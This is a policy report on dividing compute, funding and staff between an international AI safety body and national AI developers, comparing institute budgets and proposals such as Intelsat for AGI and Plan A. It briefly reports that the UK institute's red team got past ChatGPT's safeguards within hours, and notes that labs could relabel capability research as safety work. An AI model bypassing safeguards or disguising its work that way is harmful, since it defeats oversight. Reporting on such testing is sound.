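# Dividing compute, money and researchers between a global AI safety body and national AI developers

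## What would be shared, and between whom?

Building an advanced AI system and finding out whether it is safe both take many specialised chips, a lot of money, and researchers with rare skills. If governments set up an international organisation to do the safety work while individual states go on building AI in their own laboratories, someone has to decide how much of these resources each side gets. Whoever decides may also gain influence over much else. This is a problem in AI governance, the field concerned with the rules and institutions under which people develop AI.

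Nobody appears to have set up such an arrangement yet, so lessons from experience have to come from similar cases, mostly AI companies that divide up their own machines and supercomputing centres that divide theirs among scientists.

### The two organisations

A *global safety body* is an international organisation whose formal task is AI safety research, testing or oversight, rather than building frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) for its own use. Its staff would test new models for dangerous abilities, such as writing code for cyberattacks, and for behaviour that their makers did not intend. They would also study how to make models safer, for instance through different training methods. When a developer announces that a model has passed a safety threshold, the staff would try to confirm it.

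*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) assigns research to an "AI Safety Project" and compliance monitoring to a separate governance organisation. A shortage of compute would do more harm to a body that does both than to one that only does research, because it would let models be released unchecked as well as reduce the amount of research published.

Existing arrangements are looser than either. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) covers a network of national institutes, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its joint exercise in testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps). It also covers a United Nations scientific panel that assesses evidence on AI.

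A *national developer* is a laboratory or project that builds frontier AI and is run or backed by one state. Over the same year, its staff would try out ideas, train and release one or more large models, keep them running for users, and do some safety work. The developers with the most public information available are private companies, so they are only a proxy for a state-backed one.

### What the machines do

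*Compute* means processing capacity for training, testing and running AI. It is usually measured in accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, or in accelerator-hours. An accelerator-hour is one chip available for one hour.

Training is the long computation that produces a model. Experiments are the many smaller runs researchers use to find out what works before they commit to a big one. Inference is running a finished model, whether for a paying customer or a tester. The final training run is a fairly small part of what developers pay for, though training gets most of the attention. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs for released models took about 10% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and about 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly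 later periods. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other work. The sample is only three companies and the error bars are wide, though the pattern held across very different firms.

A safety body would use compute in all three ways, in different proportions. Much of its testing is inference. Its research needs experiments, and sometimes the training of a model only for study. If the safety body tests a model through the developer's own online interface, the work runs on the developer's chips, and an agreement would have to settle whether that compute counts against the safety share.

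Accelerator-hours are also a rough unit, because two organisations with equal hours can get quite different amounts of computation from them. Chips differ in speed, and Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use them less efficiently than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs.

### Why hours, money and people behave differently

*Two-Sided Market Design for Goods with Perishable Utility* (2025) treats machine time as a perishable good because capacity that nobody uses disappears when its time slot ends. The organisers of shared machines write their rules to account for this. At NERSC, an American supercomputing centre, unused allocations from 2023 did not carry over into 2024, except those under one programme. Under *Allocation Reduction Information*, from the US Department of Energy's scientific computing programme (ASCR), a project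 that has used less than 10% of its allocation by 1 November 2026 loses a quarter of the unused balance.

A safety body can save money in a quiet year and exchange it for chips or salaries later, but the exchange is slower and more expensive than it sounds. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the AI company Anthropic links its current revenue to computing capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, and pays more per unit when it has to buy at short notice. Several of its contracts also require it to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the machines. So a safety body with plenty of money but no chips could still fail to get computing capacity in time to test a model.

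Researchers differ from compute and money because they have views about where they work. An allocator can assign 10,000 chips to a new building by changing a setting, but 50 researchers may decline to move, resign, or go to a company that pays better. One partial answer is *secondment*, a temporary posting to another organisation, usually with a right of return and often with pay from the original employer. Ho and colleagues suggested dual appointments, partly because they worried that a safety project would draw safety researchers away from the laboratories that build models, where having them close by might help.

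Compute, money and researchers are each of little use without the others. Chips sit idle if nobody designs the tests to run on them, and researchers can do only part of their work without chips.

### An invented example

A *common pool* is the compute, money and researcher time on which both organisations draw. For example, it might contain 100,000 identical accelerators for one year (8,760 hours), or 876 million accelerator-hours, and the time of 1,000 qualified researchers. If the safety body asks for 40,000 accelerators and the national developer asks for 90,000, their requests total 130,000, which is 30,000 more than the pool contains.

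All these figures are fictitious, and the numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy. Denain and Wu assumed that a somewhat older chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. At that price, the machine time would cost roughly $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion. That is modest compared with OpenAI's compute spending for 2026, which its president said would be $50 billion, in testimony cited by Epoch AI.

In the example, suppose the safety body gets its 40,000 accelerators in January but its researchers arrive in February. About 29 million accelerator-hours, or 3% of the year's pool, would be lost, because unused hours can't be saved for later. The safety body could lend the idle chips to the developer for the month, but the developer may be halfway through a training run when the safety body wants them back.

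### Three decisions that people run together

"How much compute should go to safety?" can mean how large the pool is, how to divide it, or what recipients may do with their share. Different people can answer each of these questions, and a generous answer to one can make it harder to notice a stingy answer to another.

If the pool grew to 130,000 accelerators, both requests would fit and the dispute over how to divide it would stop, at least until the next round of requests. It would probably resume soon. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Anthropic has said demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply.

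The effect of a promise also depends on the size of the pool. In Gan's model, installed compute doubles every six months, so a safety team with a constant 5% share has twice as many chips after half a year. If the pool in the example grew at that pace, a guaranteed 40,000 accelerators would fall from 40% of it at the start to 20% after six months and 10% after a year. OpenAI's 2023 pledge, which Gan also cites, was for 20% of the compute the company had secured *to date*, over four years. That wording is closer to a promise of a fixed amount than of a continuing 20% share.

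Most formal work addresses division. Gan takes the stock of machines as given and asks how a single company should split it among capability research, safety research and customers. In the example, the corresponding decision is who goes without the missing 30,000 accelerators. It also matters how secure each side's share is. An *entitlement* is a share that a recipient gets under a fixed rule and that nobody can withhold at will. The *discretionary share* is the part that the person or body in charge may give, refuse or attach conditions to. A safety body might reasonably feel safer with an entitlement to 25,000 accelerators than with 40,000 at someone's discretion.

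The third decision is what the shared resources may be used for. *Earmarking* means giving money or machine time for a purpose the giver has chosen. Suppose the safety body receives all 40,000 accelerators it asked for, but may use them only to test models after their release. It couldn't use them to study a dangerous model until the public already had it.

Restrictions on how chips are used are harder to enforce than limits on their number. Gan cites work showing that cloud providers can see whether a job is training or inference, but adds that it is harder to distinguish safety research from capability research, because legitimate safety research can advance capability. A developer could relabel ordinary research as safety work. A safety body could also go outside its role by learning from its experiments how to build a better model.

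### Who might do the dividing

The *allocator* is the person, committee or organisation that decides who gets what from the common pool. There are at least five candidates:

- The developer. It runs the machines and hands over a part. SpaceX is a commercial example: in a passage of its stock-market filing that Willison (2026) reproduced, the company describes training its own model, Grok 5, while renting capacity to Anthropic, a competitor, for $1.25 billion a month. Either party may end the deal on 90 days' notice (Tom's Hardware reports that this right begins only after initial periods that end in early 2027). Anthropic has several other suppliers. That gives it an *outside option*, meaning what a recipient could still obtain elsewhere after a refusal. A safety body might have none.
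- The safety body. It holds the machines and releases hours to the developer, perhaps only after the previous model has passed its tests.
- A board of states, on which member governments vote. The developer's home government would presumably have a seat, and so would its rivals. Control of chips gives some states a stronger hand from the start: Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency alongside a separate US-led developer, with access to advanced chips as a main reason for countries to join.
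- An independent committee of experts who work for neither side. The difficulty is finding them in a field with so few qualified people, most of whom have worked for a developer or hope to.
- A market. Both organisations receive money and bid for machine time. The split then follows their budgets, so whoever sets the budgets is doing much of the allocating.

Parts of such a market are under construction. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes compute futures that the exchange operator CME Group and the data firm Silicon Data announced in May 2026, subject to regulatory approval. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, about one month of one chip. The contracts settle in cash, so they could protect a safety body's budget against a jump in rental prices but wouldn't deliver any machines.

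Mixtures are also possible, such as a board that fixes entitlements and a committee that hands out the rest. Even inside one company, allocation today can be less orderly than people assume. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split.

### Two worries

People who think about this arrangement tend to fear one of two outcomes, and both fears seem reasonable.

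A safety body that depends on a developer may be unable to criticise it. Even without a threat, the body's director might soften a report on a model that is about to fail a test, knowing that its developer will supply next year's accelerators. The body may also depend on developers for access to their models. Ho and colleagues expected a safety project to obtain models through agreements with leading developers, and expected those agreements to be hard to negotiate because the models are valuable business assets. However, a developer benefits from having a tester the public believes, and cutting the tester's computing hours straight after a bad report would draw attention to the report.

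The opposite fear is that a safety body that controls a developer's machines may become the developer's unelected manager. Suppose the developer's plan needs 90,000 accelerators from March. The safety body can grant 60,000, or grant the full number in November. Either choice settles which model the developer builds this year and when, though no treaty or vote gave the safety body that decision. It would have *real authority*, effective control over what happens, without *formal authority*, the right to decide. Some people would welcome a safety body with the power to slow a developer down. If member states want that, they can write the power into the mandate openly and say who may overrule the body, rather than let the power develop through the scheduling of machine time.

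Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) makes a related argument about merging Western AI projects into one. It warns that a single project would leave fewer outsiders with the expertise and incentive to expose malpractice, and that the project's checks and balances would depend on policy, which is easier to reverse than pressure from competitors. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Forethought offers this as an uncertain best guess about developers, but the reasoning seems to apply to any sole holder of compute, including a safety body.

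Separate machines for each side would ease both worries, but chips would sit idle more often because neither side could easily use the other's spare ones. The safety body would also still have to ask the developer for the models.

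## How much compute, money and staff do safety bodies and developers have today?

The national institutes that test AI models for their own governments are the nearest guide to the resources a global safety body might have. Britain's is the best funded, according to a Bloomberg column in Mint. Its yearly budget is still less than 0.2% of what OpenAI expects to spend on compute alone in 2026.

### Two national institutes

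The UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the government's science and technology department, reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. The funding is about $88 million at the exchange rate used in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express in May 2026. Mint gives a figure of £240 million and The Indian Express gives £360 million, but these seem to be totals for several years.

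The £66 million annual budget may soon be out of date. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AFP doesn't give the period the money covers. Spread over four years, it would add £30 million a year, or 45%, but if it all came in a single year it would nearly triple the budget.

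The American counterpart, part of the US standards agency NIST, is much smaller. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026, the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. A few months earlier, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the British institute had almost six times as much funding as the American one. Both can be right because Transformer also counted half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which brings the centre's funding to about $15 million this year.

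FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI's base funding has stayed at $10 million for three fiscal years. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which suggests that CAISI employs around 30 people. If so, its appropriation comes to roughly $330,000 per person, which has to cover salaries, office costs and machines.

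Several figures are in play for the fiscal year that began in October 2026:

- Up to $15 million, from the House Appropriations Committee (2026). Part of this must go to grants for securing AI chips and verifying where they are, so it is earmarked, and the increase for testing would be smaller than it looks.
- $20 million a year, in a bill that would give the centre a basis in law. A bill of this kind authorises spending, but Congress still has to appropriate the money separately.
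- $27 million, in the White House's own request. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the increase would also support 34 new AI posts.
- Around $100 million, which the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told the same committee would be closer to the real need. He had withdrawn an amendment for that amount.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working from a draft of its spending bill on 12 November. Even at Obernolte's figure, the American centre's budget would be only slightly larger than the British institute's is now.

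Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, according to The Indian Express, so a global body might have other contributors. A body funded only by the entire British and American budgets would have about $98 million a year.

### Which machines can the institutes use?

The British institute advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of compute. The machines belong to the AI Research Resource, a national pool of computing for AI work, and to the country's exascale programme (an exascale computer can do a billion billion calculations per second). The £1.5 billion is the total value of machines that others also use, and the institute does not say how many hours it can claim. "Priority" seems to mean earlier access to the machines rather than a guaranteed amount of time on them.

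Some of the computing capacity may not exist yet. The UK government plans to spend over £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030, and up to £750 million on a new national supercomputer service in Edinburgh.

The queue for the AI Research Resource is also getting longer. Start-ups backed by a government fund use it too, and Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months for over 67 million GPU-hours, enough to keep about 7,600 chips busy for a year. Some of the applicants want to build frontier models. This makes the resource the closest existing thing to a common pool, though the safety body is national rather than global and the developers are start-ups. If the institute and a start-up want the same machines in the same week, "priority" suggests that the institute goes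 first, but it is less clear how much it could take before the start-ups objected.

Companies have started to add compute of their own:

- NVIDIA, which makes most of the leading AI chips, has promised British researchers $50 million of compute a year for five years. It must go to work on the safety and security of AI agents, and most of it is for the wider research community.
- OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in model credits and access alongside a new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). The government itself is putting £100 million into the lab.
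- Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is providing up to £5 million of credits through the institute's Alignment Project, which the UK government set up to fund outside researchers.

These are large sums for this field. NVIDIA's yearly gift, at the company's own valuation, is worth more than half the institute's budget. But the institute doesn't appear to be the main recipient of any of the three gifts, and they have different uses. Researchers can use credits for a company's models only to query those models, while NVIDIA's chips might let them train a different model for comparison.

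In the United States, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes voluntary agreements with developers and joint work with the Department of Energy, but lists no computing hardware. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving the centre to another department. One candidate is the Department of Energy, which already has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

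### Public compute for science

Governments pay for a good deal of AI computing, mostly for science. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reports $159 million in a second phase of project awards under the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's programme for using AI in research, which is about 16 times CAISSI's annual appropriation. The White House has pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

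Universities get computing separately, through the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and students access to computing, data and models from public and private providers. Its pilot began in 2024 and has supported more than 800 projects, according to *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026). Supercomputing centres in San Diego and Texas will jointly run a new operations centre to oversee the providers and make the pilot permanent. The advocacy group ARI welcomed a spending bill with $30 million of new money for the resource, three times CAISSI's annual funding.

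Some of these projects may well concern safety, so the two kinds of spending may overlap. A government that wanted to equip a safety body quickly could probably do so by reassigning computing time on machines it already pays for. University scientists would lose that time and would presumably object.

### The gap with developers

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX comes to $15 billion over a full year. The table below compares that sum and OpenAI's 2026 compute bill with the institutes' budgets.

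| Organisation | Money per year | Staff | Compute | Source of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million (about $88 million), before the October addition | Over 100 technical staff | Priority access to a stock worth over £1.5 billion; no hours stated | UK government |
| CAISSI | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Around 30, inferred from Transformer | None listed by NIST | None listed by NIST |
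| OpenAI | $50 billion on compute alone | Not compared | Whatever $50 billion buys | Not compared |
| Anthropic | $15 billion on one compute contract | Not compared | Rented capacity | SpaceX and several others |

OpenAI's compute spending is about 570 times the British institute's budget and 5,000 times CAISSI's appropriation. Anthropic pays SpaceX the equivalent of the British budget in about two days and the American one in six hours.

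These ratios compare one company's spending on compute with an institute's total spending, including staff, so they understate the difference in total resources. But much of a developer's compute serves customers, and counting it overstates the difference that matters, because a safety body has no customers.

Capital spending is even harder to compare. Tom's Hardware counted about $725 billion of planned investment for 2026 at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, more than 8,000 times the British institute's budget. But that money buys buildings and chips that last for years, and the companies rent many of them to other firms. If the assets lasted five years on average, the yearly cost would be $145 billion, about 1,650 times the institute's budget. Britain's £1.5 billion (about $2 billion) stock of public compute is a fairer comparison for capital spending. The four companies plan to invest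 roughly 360 times that in one year, while the British figure covers several years of building.

Comparing numbers of chips gives a similar result. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking puts the largest operational AI data centre, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. If each chip, with its cooling and networking, draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts (an assumption, since designs vary), that is enough power for roughly 470,000 to 630,000 chips. At the rental prices that Denain and Wu assumed, the British institute could rent between 3,300 and 6,700 chips for a year if it spent its whole budget on them, compared with the 40,000 that the invented safety body in the earlier example asked for.

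### Which resource is scarcest?

The gap between safety bodies and developers is widest in compute, but a tester doesn't have to match a developer's spending. The British institute's red team, which simulates attacks on models, got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Indian Express. In another test, the team used a program to send a chatbot thousands of prompts. This takes little compute by a developer's standards, so a lack of chips probably isn't what limits an institute in this kind of work.

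Testing AI agents takes more compute, money and staff. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies such tests, told the Associated Press that checking whether an agent booked the right flight is not enough, because it may have made a serious mistake on the way. A person or another program has to examine every step. Longer tests use more machine time and more staff attention, and staff attention seems harder to expand. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the government struggles to recruit evaluators who could earn more in the private sector. Higher budgets would help, at least up to a point, so for CAISI, which has perhaps 30 people, the shortages of money and staff are almost the same problem.

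An institute can't simply buy access to unreleased models. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026 over fears about the model's hacking ability, the British institute was the only government organisation outside the US to receive it for safety testing. At least six other countries with their own institutes didn't receive it, whatever their budgets. The British institute's relationships with developers are voluntary, as the Mint column notes. Transformer describes US export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Such controls could shut out a foreign tester even if the developer wanted to give it access.

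So for a global body whose main job is testing, access looks like the scarcest of the three. This is uncertain because access partly depends on skill. Xander Davies, who leads the British red team, says companies use its findings to strengthen their systems, which gives them a reason to invite it back. A new body with weak staff might get fewer invitations. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. The difference might be due to the British institute's larger staff or budget, or to closer relations with the companies, but the documents alone aren't enough to tell which.

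For safety research, the order would probably change. A body that wanted to train large models with different methods and compare the results would need its own machines for months, and access to a developer's finished model would not be a substitute. At today's rental prices, even the combined British and American budgets would cover at most about 7,500 chips for a year, with no money left to pay researchers.

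## Who would allocate resources under the existing proposals?

A safety body with so little money would have to use machines that somebody else owns or controls. No published proposal seems to divide one pool of chips between a global safety body and a national developer. But several would give someone the power to decide where chips go, adopt a budget or limit what the machines may do, which is the closest they come to allocating a shared pool.

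Three recent proposals are detailed enough to check. In one, a group of countries would build AI together. In another, companies would keep building it below a limit that the US and China set jointly. The third, the most restrictive, would stop almost all frontier training.

### Weighted votes in a shared developer

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a plan for a multinational developer, "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on an international satellite organisation. Its nine founding members would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries that matter for chipmaking (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Members would buy equity, and the project would use the money to hire one or more companies to build AGI. Half of its computing capacity would be in the US and half in other founding countries. Forethought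 presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. A finished treaty would have to settle what the plan leaves open.

Voting power is proportional to equity. The US holds 52%, and the eight other founders appear to hold 15% in total, since the shares would otherwise add up to more than 100%. Countries in good standing, which roughly means those that haven't trained very large models without permission or attacked a member, share 10%. The project sells the remaining 23% in stages to new members, including companies.

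Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US, with 52%, can pass or block them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. If every share carries a vote, the US can block a major decision alone but needs almost 15 more percentage points to pass one. The other eight founders together hold 15%, which brings all nine to 67%, just over two thirds. If one of the eight refused, the rest would need a newer member's votes to make up the difference.

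The result changes if some shares carry no votes. Companies can buy part of the 23% but can't vote with it, and unsold shares presumably carry no votes either. It is less clear whether the 10% carries votes, because Forethought reserves it for all countries in good standing but lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only.

| Shares that carry votes | Total, in points | US share of the votes | Can the US reach two thirds alone? |
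|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| All except the 23% for sale | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

Before other countries buy in, the US alone would have two thirds of the votes, though that might not last long. If the shares for countries in good standing carry votes, new member countries would need to buy only slightly more than 1% of the equity to bring the US below two thirds. If those shares don't carry votes, they would need more than 11%. The timing of each sale looks like an ordinary decision, which the US controls. Selling to companies would raise money without reducing the US's voting power.

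Forethought's main proposal would prevent the US from making major decisions alone by requiring the agreement of at least two thirds of the founding members, as well as two thirds of the votes. With nine founders, the US would need five others to agree, and any four of the smaller founders could block a decision however few votes they held. But the draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the votes. This may well be an oversight, but if governments signed the text as it stands, the US could at first make even major decisions alone.

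In both versions, a simple majority decides everything except a list of major decisions, and neither list includes budgets or the division of compute. By default, the US would therefore set the budget and decide how many chips go to safety work. In the main proposal, the major decisions are the goals that the AI is trained to follow, the release of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment. The draft treaty adds the choice of company, commercial rights, membership disputes, enforcement and changes to the treaty itself.

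The other founders have a few ways around this. Both lists are open-ended, so these founders could argue that dividing compute is also a major decision. The draft treaty also requires two thirds of the votes for a "responsible scaling policy", a set of safety conditions that a developer must meet as its models become more capable. That policy might include a minimum share of compute for testing. Some founders also have influence beyond their votes. Forethought suggests that countries in the chip supply chain could get the US to join by threatening to withhold chips or the machines that make them, and presumably they could repeat the threat over a budget.

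Suppose the project's safety staff want 40,000 of the 100,000 accelerators in the earlier invented example, and the US votes to give them 20,000. Testing runs late. If the founders' condition applies, four of the smaller founders can refuse to deploy the model until the staff finish testing. They can delay the release but can't get the staff more accelerators. This seems bad for everyone, because the members would be fighting over the budget months after voting on it, while a finished model waits to be deployed.

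The contractor that does the training might have more day-to-day influence over allocation than the board. Forethought doesn't specify whether the project or the contractor would schedule the machines. If the contractor does, the board may learn only afterwards how much computing time went to safety research.

### A ceiling that rises

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario describing what the group thinks governments should do rather than what it expects them to do. In its "Plan A", the US and China make a deal that delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the deal would work.

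The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies design or make them, so the governments can order those companies to sell only to licensed customers. The governments also trace existing chips, of which the forecasters estimate they could find 98.5%, and move them into licensed data centres that the other country's auditors may inspect. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek continue to train and sell models there, but only up to a capability ceiling.

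Both governments raise the ceiling at the same time and at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause it at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans. The plan is then to spend about a decade using such models to work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and many other problems.

By setting the ceiling, the governments would allocate permission to train stronger models, but developers would still decide how to use their own chips. Say the national developer in the invented example has 60,000 accelerators and reaches the ceiling in June. It can't train a stronger model until both governments agree to raise the limit, so it will probably use the machines to serve customers or to make its current model cheaper to run. It doesn't have to lend any of them to the safety body, so a government that wants more safety research would need another rule besides the ceiling.

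A ceiling also sets developers back by different amounts, depending on how advanced they are. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, puts the American lead over China at perhaps eight months. If so, a ceiling at the level of the best Chinese model would set American companies back about eight months and would not affect Chinese companies at first. The AI Futures Project counts on a similar effect in *Introducing Plan A*, which says an enforced tie would appeal to China because China is currently behind.

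Licensing chip buyers is closer to allocation in the ordinary sense. But *Introducing Plan A* doesn't explain how the governments would choose between two licensed companies that want the same chips. Perhaps the companies would bid, in which case the governments would decide who may enter the market and prices would determine who gets the chips.

Plan A sets numerical quotas in one area. The critique reports a worldwide cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip often used as a unit of compute) for consumer AI services that promise to keep no record of what users type, 100 million for services that make a weaker version of that promise, and 100 billion for services that make no such promise. So the forecasters were willing to divide compute by purpose when the issue was privacy and monitoring. *Introducing Plan A* describes billions of AIs working on alignment, which would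 take an enormous amount of compute, but does not specify who would decide how many.

### A freeze with two vetoes

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stopping frontier training, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods.

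One draft agreement sets up an Executive Council, whose initial members are the US and China, and a technical body that tracks chips, checks what they are doing and tests models. The Council adopts the budget and sets the scale for *assessed contributions*, the payments its members owe to fund it. The Council can act only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions.

Either government could therefore hold up the money for the organisation that inspects it. The draft doesn't settle whether last year's budget would continue during a deadlock, which could matter more to a small inspectorate than its formal powers. Its head, the Director-General, seems better protected, because if the Council needs consensus to recall the Director-General, neither government could do it alone.

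Under the draft, owners keep their chips, but any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared, monitored facility. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs). That is slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side may refuse.

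These limits would remove most of the competition for training time. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the banned amount of training compute. At the same efficiency, the 90,000 accelerators requested by the developer in the invented example would reach it in about three hours, if they were H100s. A developer permitted one training run would therefore need little machine time for it. Most of the pool would go to running existing models, and disputes would be about which training runs to permit. The Council may also limit yearly chip production to replacements and modest growth, so the same two governments would control the size of the pool.

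The technical body can exempt activities such as safety evaluations from the training limits, subject to either government's veto. Developers must give it copies of models from monitored training runs on request, which would solve the access problem that today's national institutes have. It can test models at its own facilities or in monitored data centres. But Scher and colleagues don't say how many chips this testing would get, or who would pay when the body uses privately owned machines.

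The technical body may also limit the speed of other people's chips, or the connections between them, to make monitoring easier. If it can't verify that chips are free of prohibited work, their owners must switch them off. Both powers can reduce a developer's compute without moving its chips to another organisation.

In urgent cases the Director-General, who heads a safety organisation, can change the training limits for every large cluster in the member states without waiting for the Council. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

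### When governments disagree

*Is it Actually a Deal?* mainly criticizes Plan A for having no procedure for settling disputes between governments. It cites an episode in the scenario in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators are content with this, but American regulators and outside risk assessors want a ban, because tests before release wouldn't cover abilities that a model picked up later. The American president phones Xi Jinping, they threaten each other, and Xi finally accepts a ban that also applies to the US.

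The critic thinks an agreement is meant to replace this kind of contest. Under the plan, each country could destroy the other's computing capacity but would lose its own, and governments would want to know how they could resolve a dispute before it went that far. The critic also doubts that a procedure for doing so would be easy to design, because one that suited the US would tend not to suit China, and neither would want a third country to have the deciding vote.

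One of the scenario's authors replied in the comments that the group had debated how much structure to include, and still thought it had made the right choice. The author argued that openness about research and the mutual threat to computing would improve on the present situation even without a fixed procedure, and said the group would gladly adopt a better structure if someone proposed one. The critic answered that the lack of structure would itself discourage governments from signing.

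Friedman makes a similar objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Both countries may fear uncontrolled AI, but that doesn't determine who sets the capability thresholds or who keeps the technological lead.

The author's reply is reasonable for a rare yes-or-no question, such as whether to agree on a ban, which two leaders can settle in a phone call. But somebody has to divide computing time every week, and many of the disputes would be too small or too technical to reach the leaders. If Plan A had a common pool, it would need officials to divide it according to a rule.

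A written procedure doesn't guarantee a decision. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The complaint can then go to the Executive Council, which may require a violator to give up AI hardware. But the Council needs consensus, so the US or China could apparently block a penalty against itself.

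What happens while nobody agrees may matter more. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a medium-sized training run can't start unless both countries' inspectors approve, so deadlock favours caution. Deadlock over the budget has the opposite effect, because the inspectors may go unpaid. In the 2031 episode, the Chinese company could presumably have continued if the phone call had failed, unless the US was ready to carry out a threat. Intelsat for AGI avoids deadlock on ordinary matters by always giving the US enough votes to decide them, which suits the US more than a member that wants more safety testing.

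Some readers worry more about what governments might agree to than about deadlock. A commenter on the critique argued that governments able to carry out a plan with safeguards for everyone else could also agree on a version without them. A defender of Plan A accepted that advanced AI tends to concentrate power, but thought that several governments, some of them democracies, would be much less dangerous than one dictator. Two governments dividing a common pool might likewise agree quickly but leave the safety body short of chips, if both would rather have them for their own developers.

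### Who judges safety?

The table sorts the three designs by allocator.

| Design | Main allocator | Where the machines are | Who sets the budget | Who judges safety | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | A board of states with weighted votes; the US alone on ordinary matters | Project data centres, half of them in the US by capacity | The board, apparently by simple majority | The same board, for deployment and the AI's goals | The safety share; who schedules the machines |
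| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | The US and China for chip supply and the ceiling; companies for daily use | Licensed data centres that both countries audit | No shared budget | The two governments, with regulators and outside assessors | How governments settle disputes; compute for alignment research |
| Draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | The US and China by consensus, with a technical body under them | Monitored facilities, with the existing owners | The Executive Council, by consensus | The technical body, plus inspectors from both countries | The budget during a deadlock; compute for the body's own tests |

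Governments, not independent experts, make the final decision in all three designs. Only Scher and colleagues propose a separate international organisation for safety.

Of the existing proposals, Intelsat for AGI links allocation most closely to safety decisions, because the board that pays for a training run also decides whether to deploy the result. After spending perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars, its members would find it hard to vote against release, though they would all share the loss if they did. Under Plan A, the American and Chinese governments judge each other's companies, so either may gain by finding a rival's method unsafe. Chinese officials would therefore have trouble believing an American official who asked for a ban on a Chinese technique, even if the official were right.

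Scher and colleagues partly separate control of resources from testing. The Council controls the money and the technical body does the testing, but the technical body can also restrict how chips run. Belfield's plan goes further by making the agency and the developer separate organisations, so the people who test a model would not work for the people who build it.

Even a separation between inspection and allocation could be weaker than it looks. Belfield and Forethought both propose using access to advanced chips to attract members. If a country could lose that access when inspectors found it had broken the safety rules, those inspectors would be deciding who gets compute, even if they had no chips to hand out.

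## What share should go to safety work?

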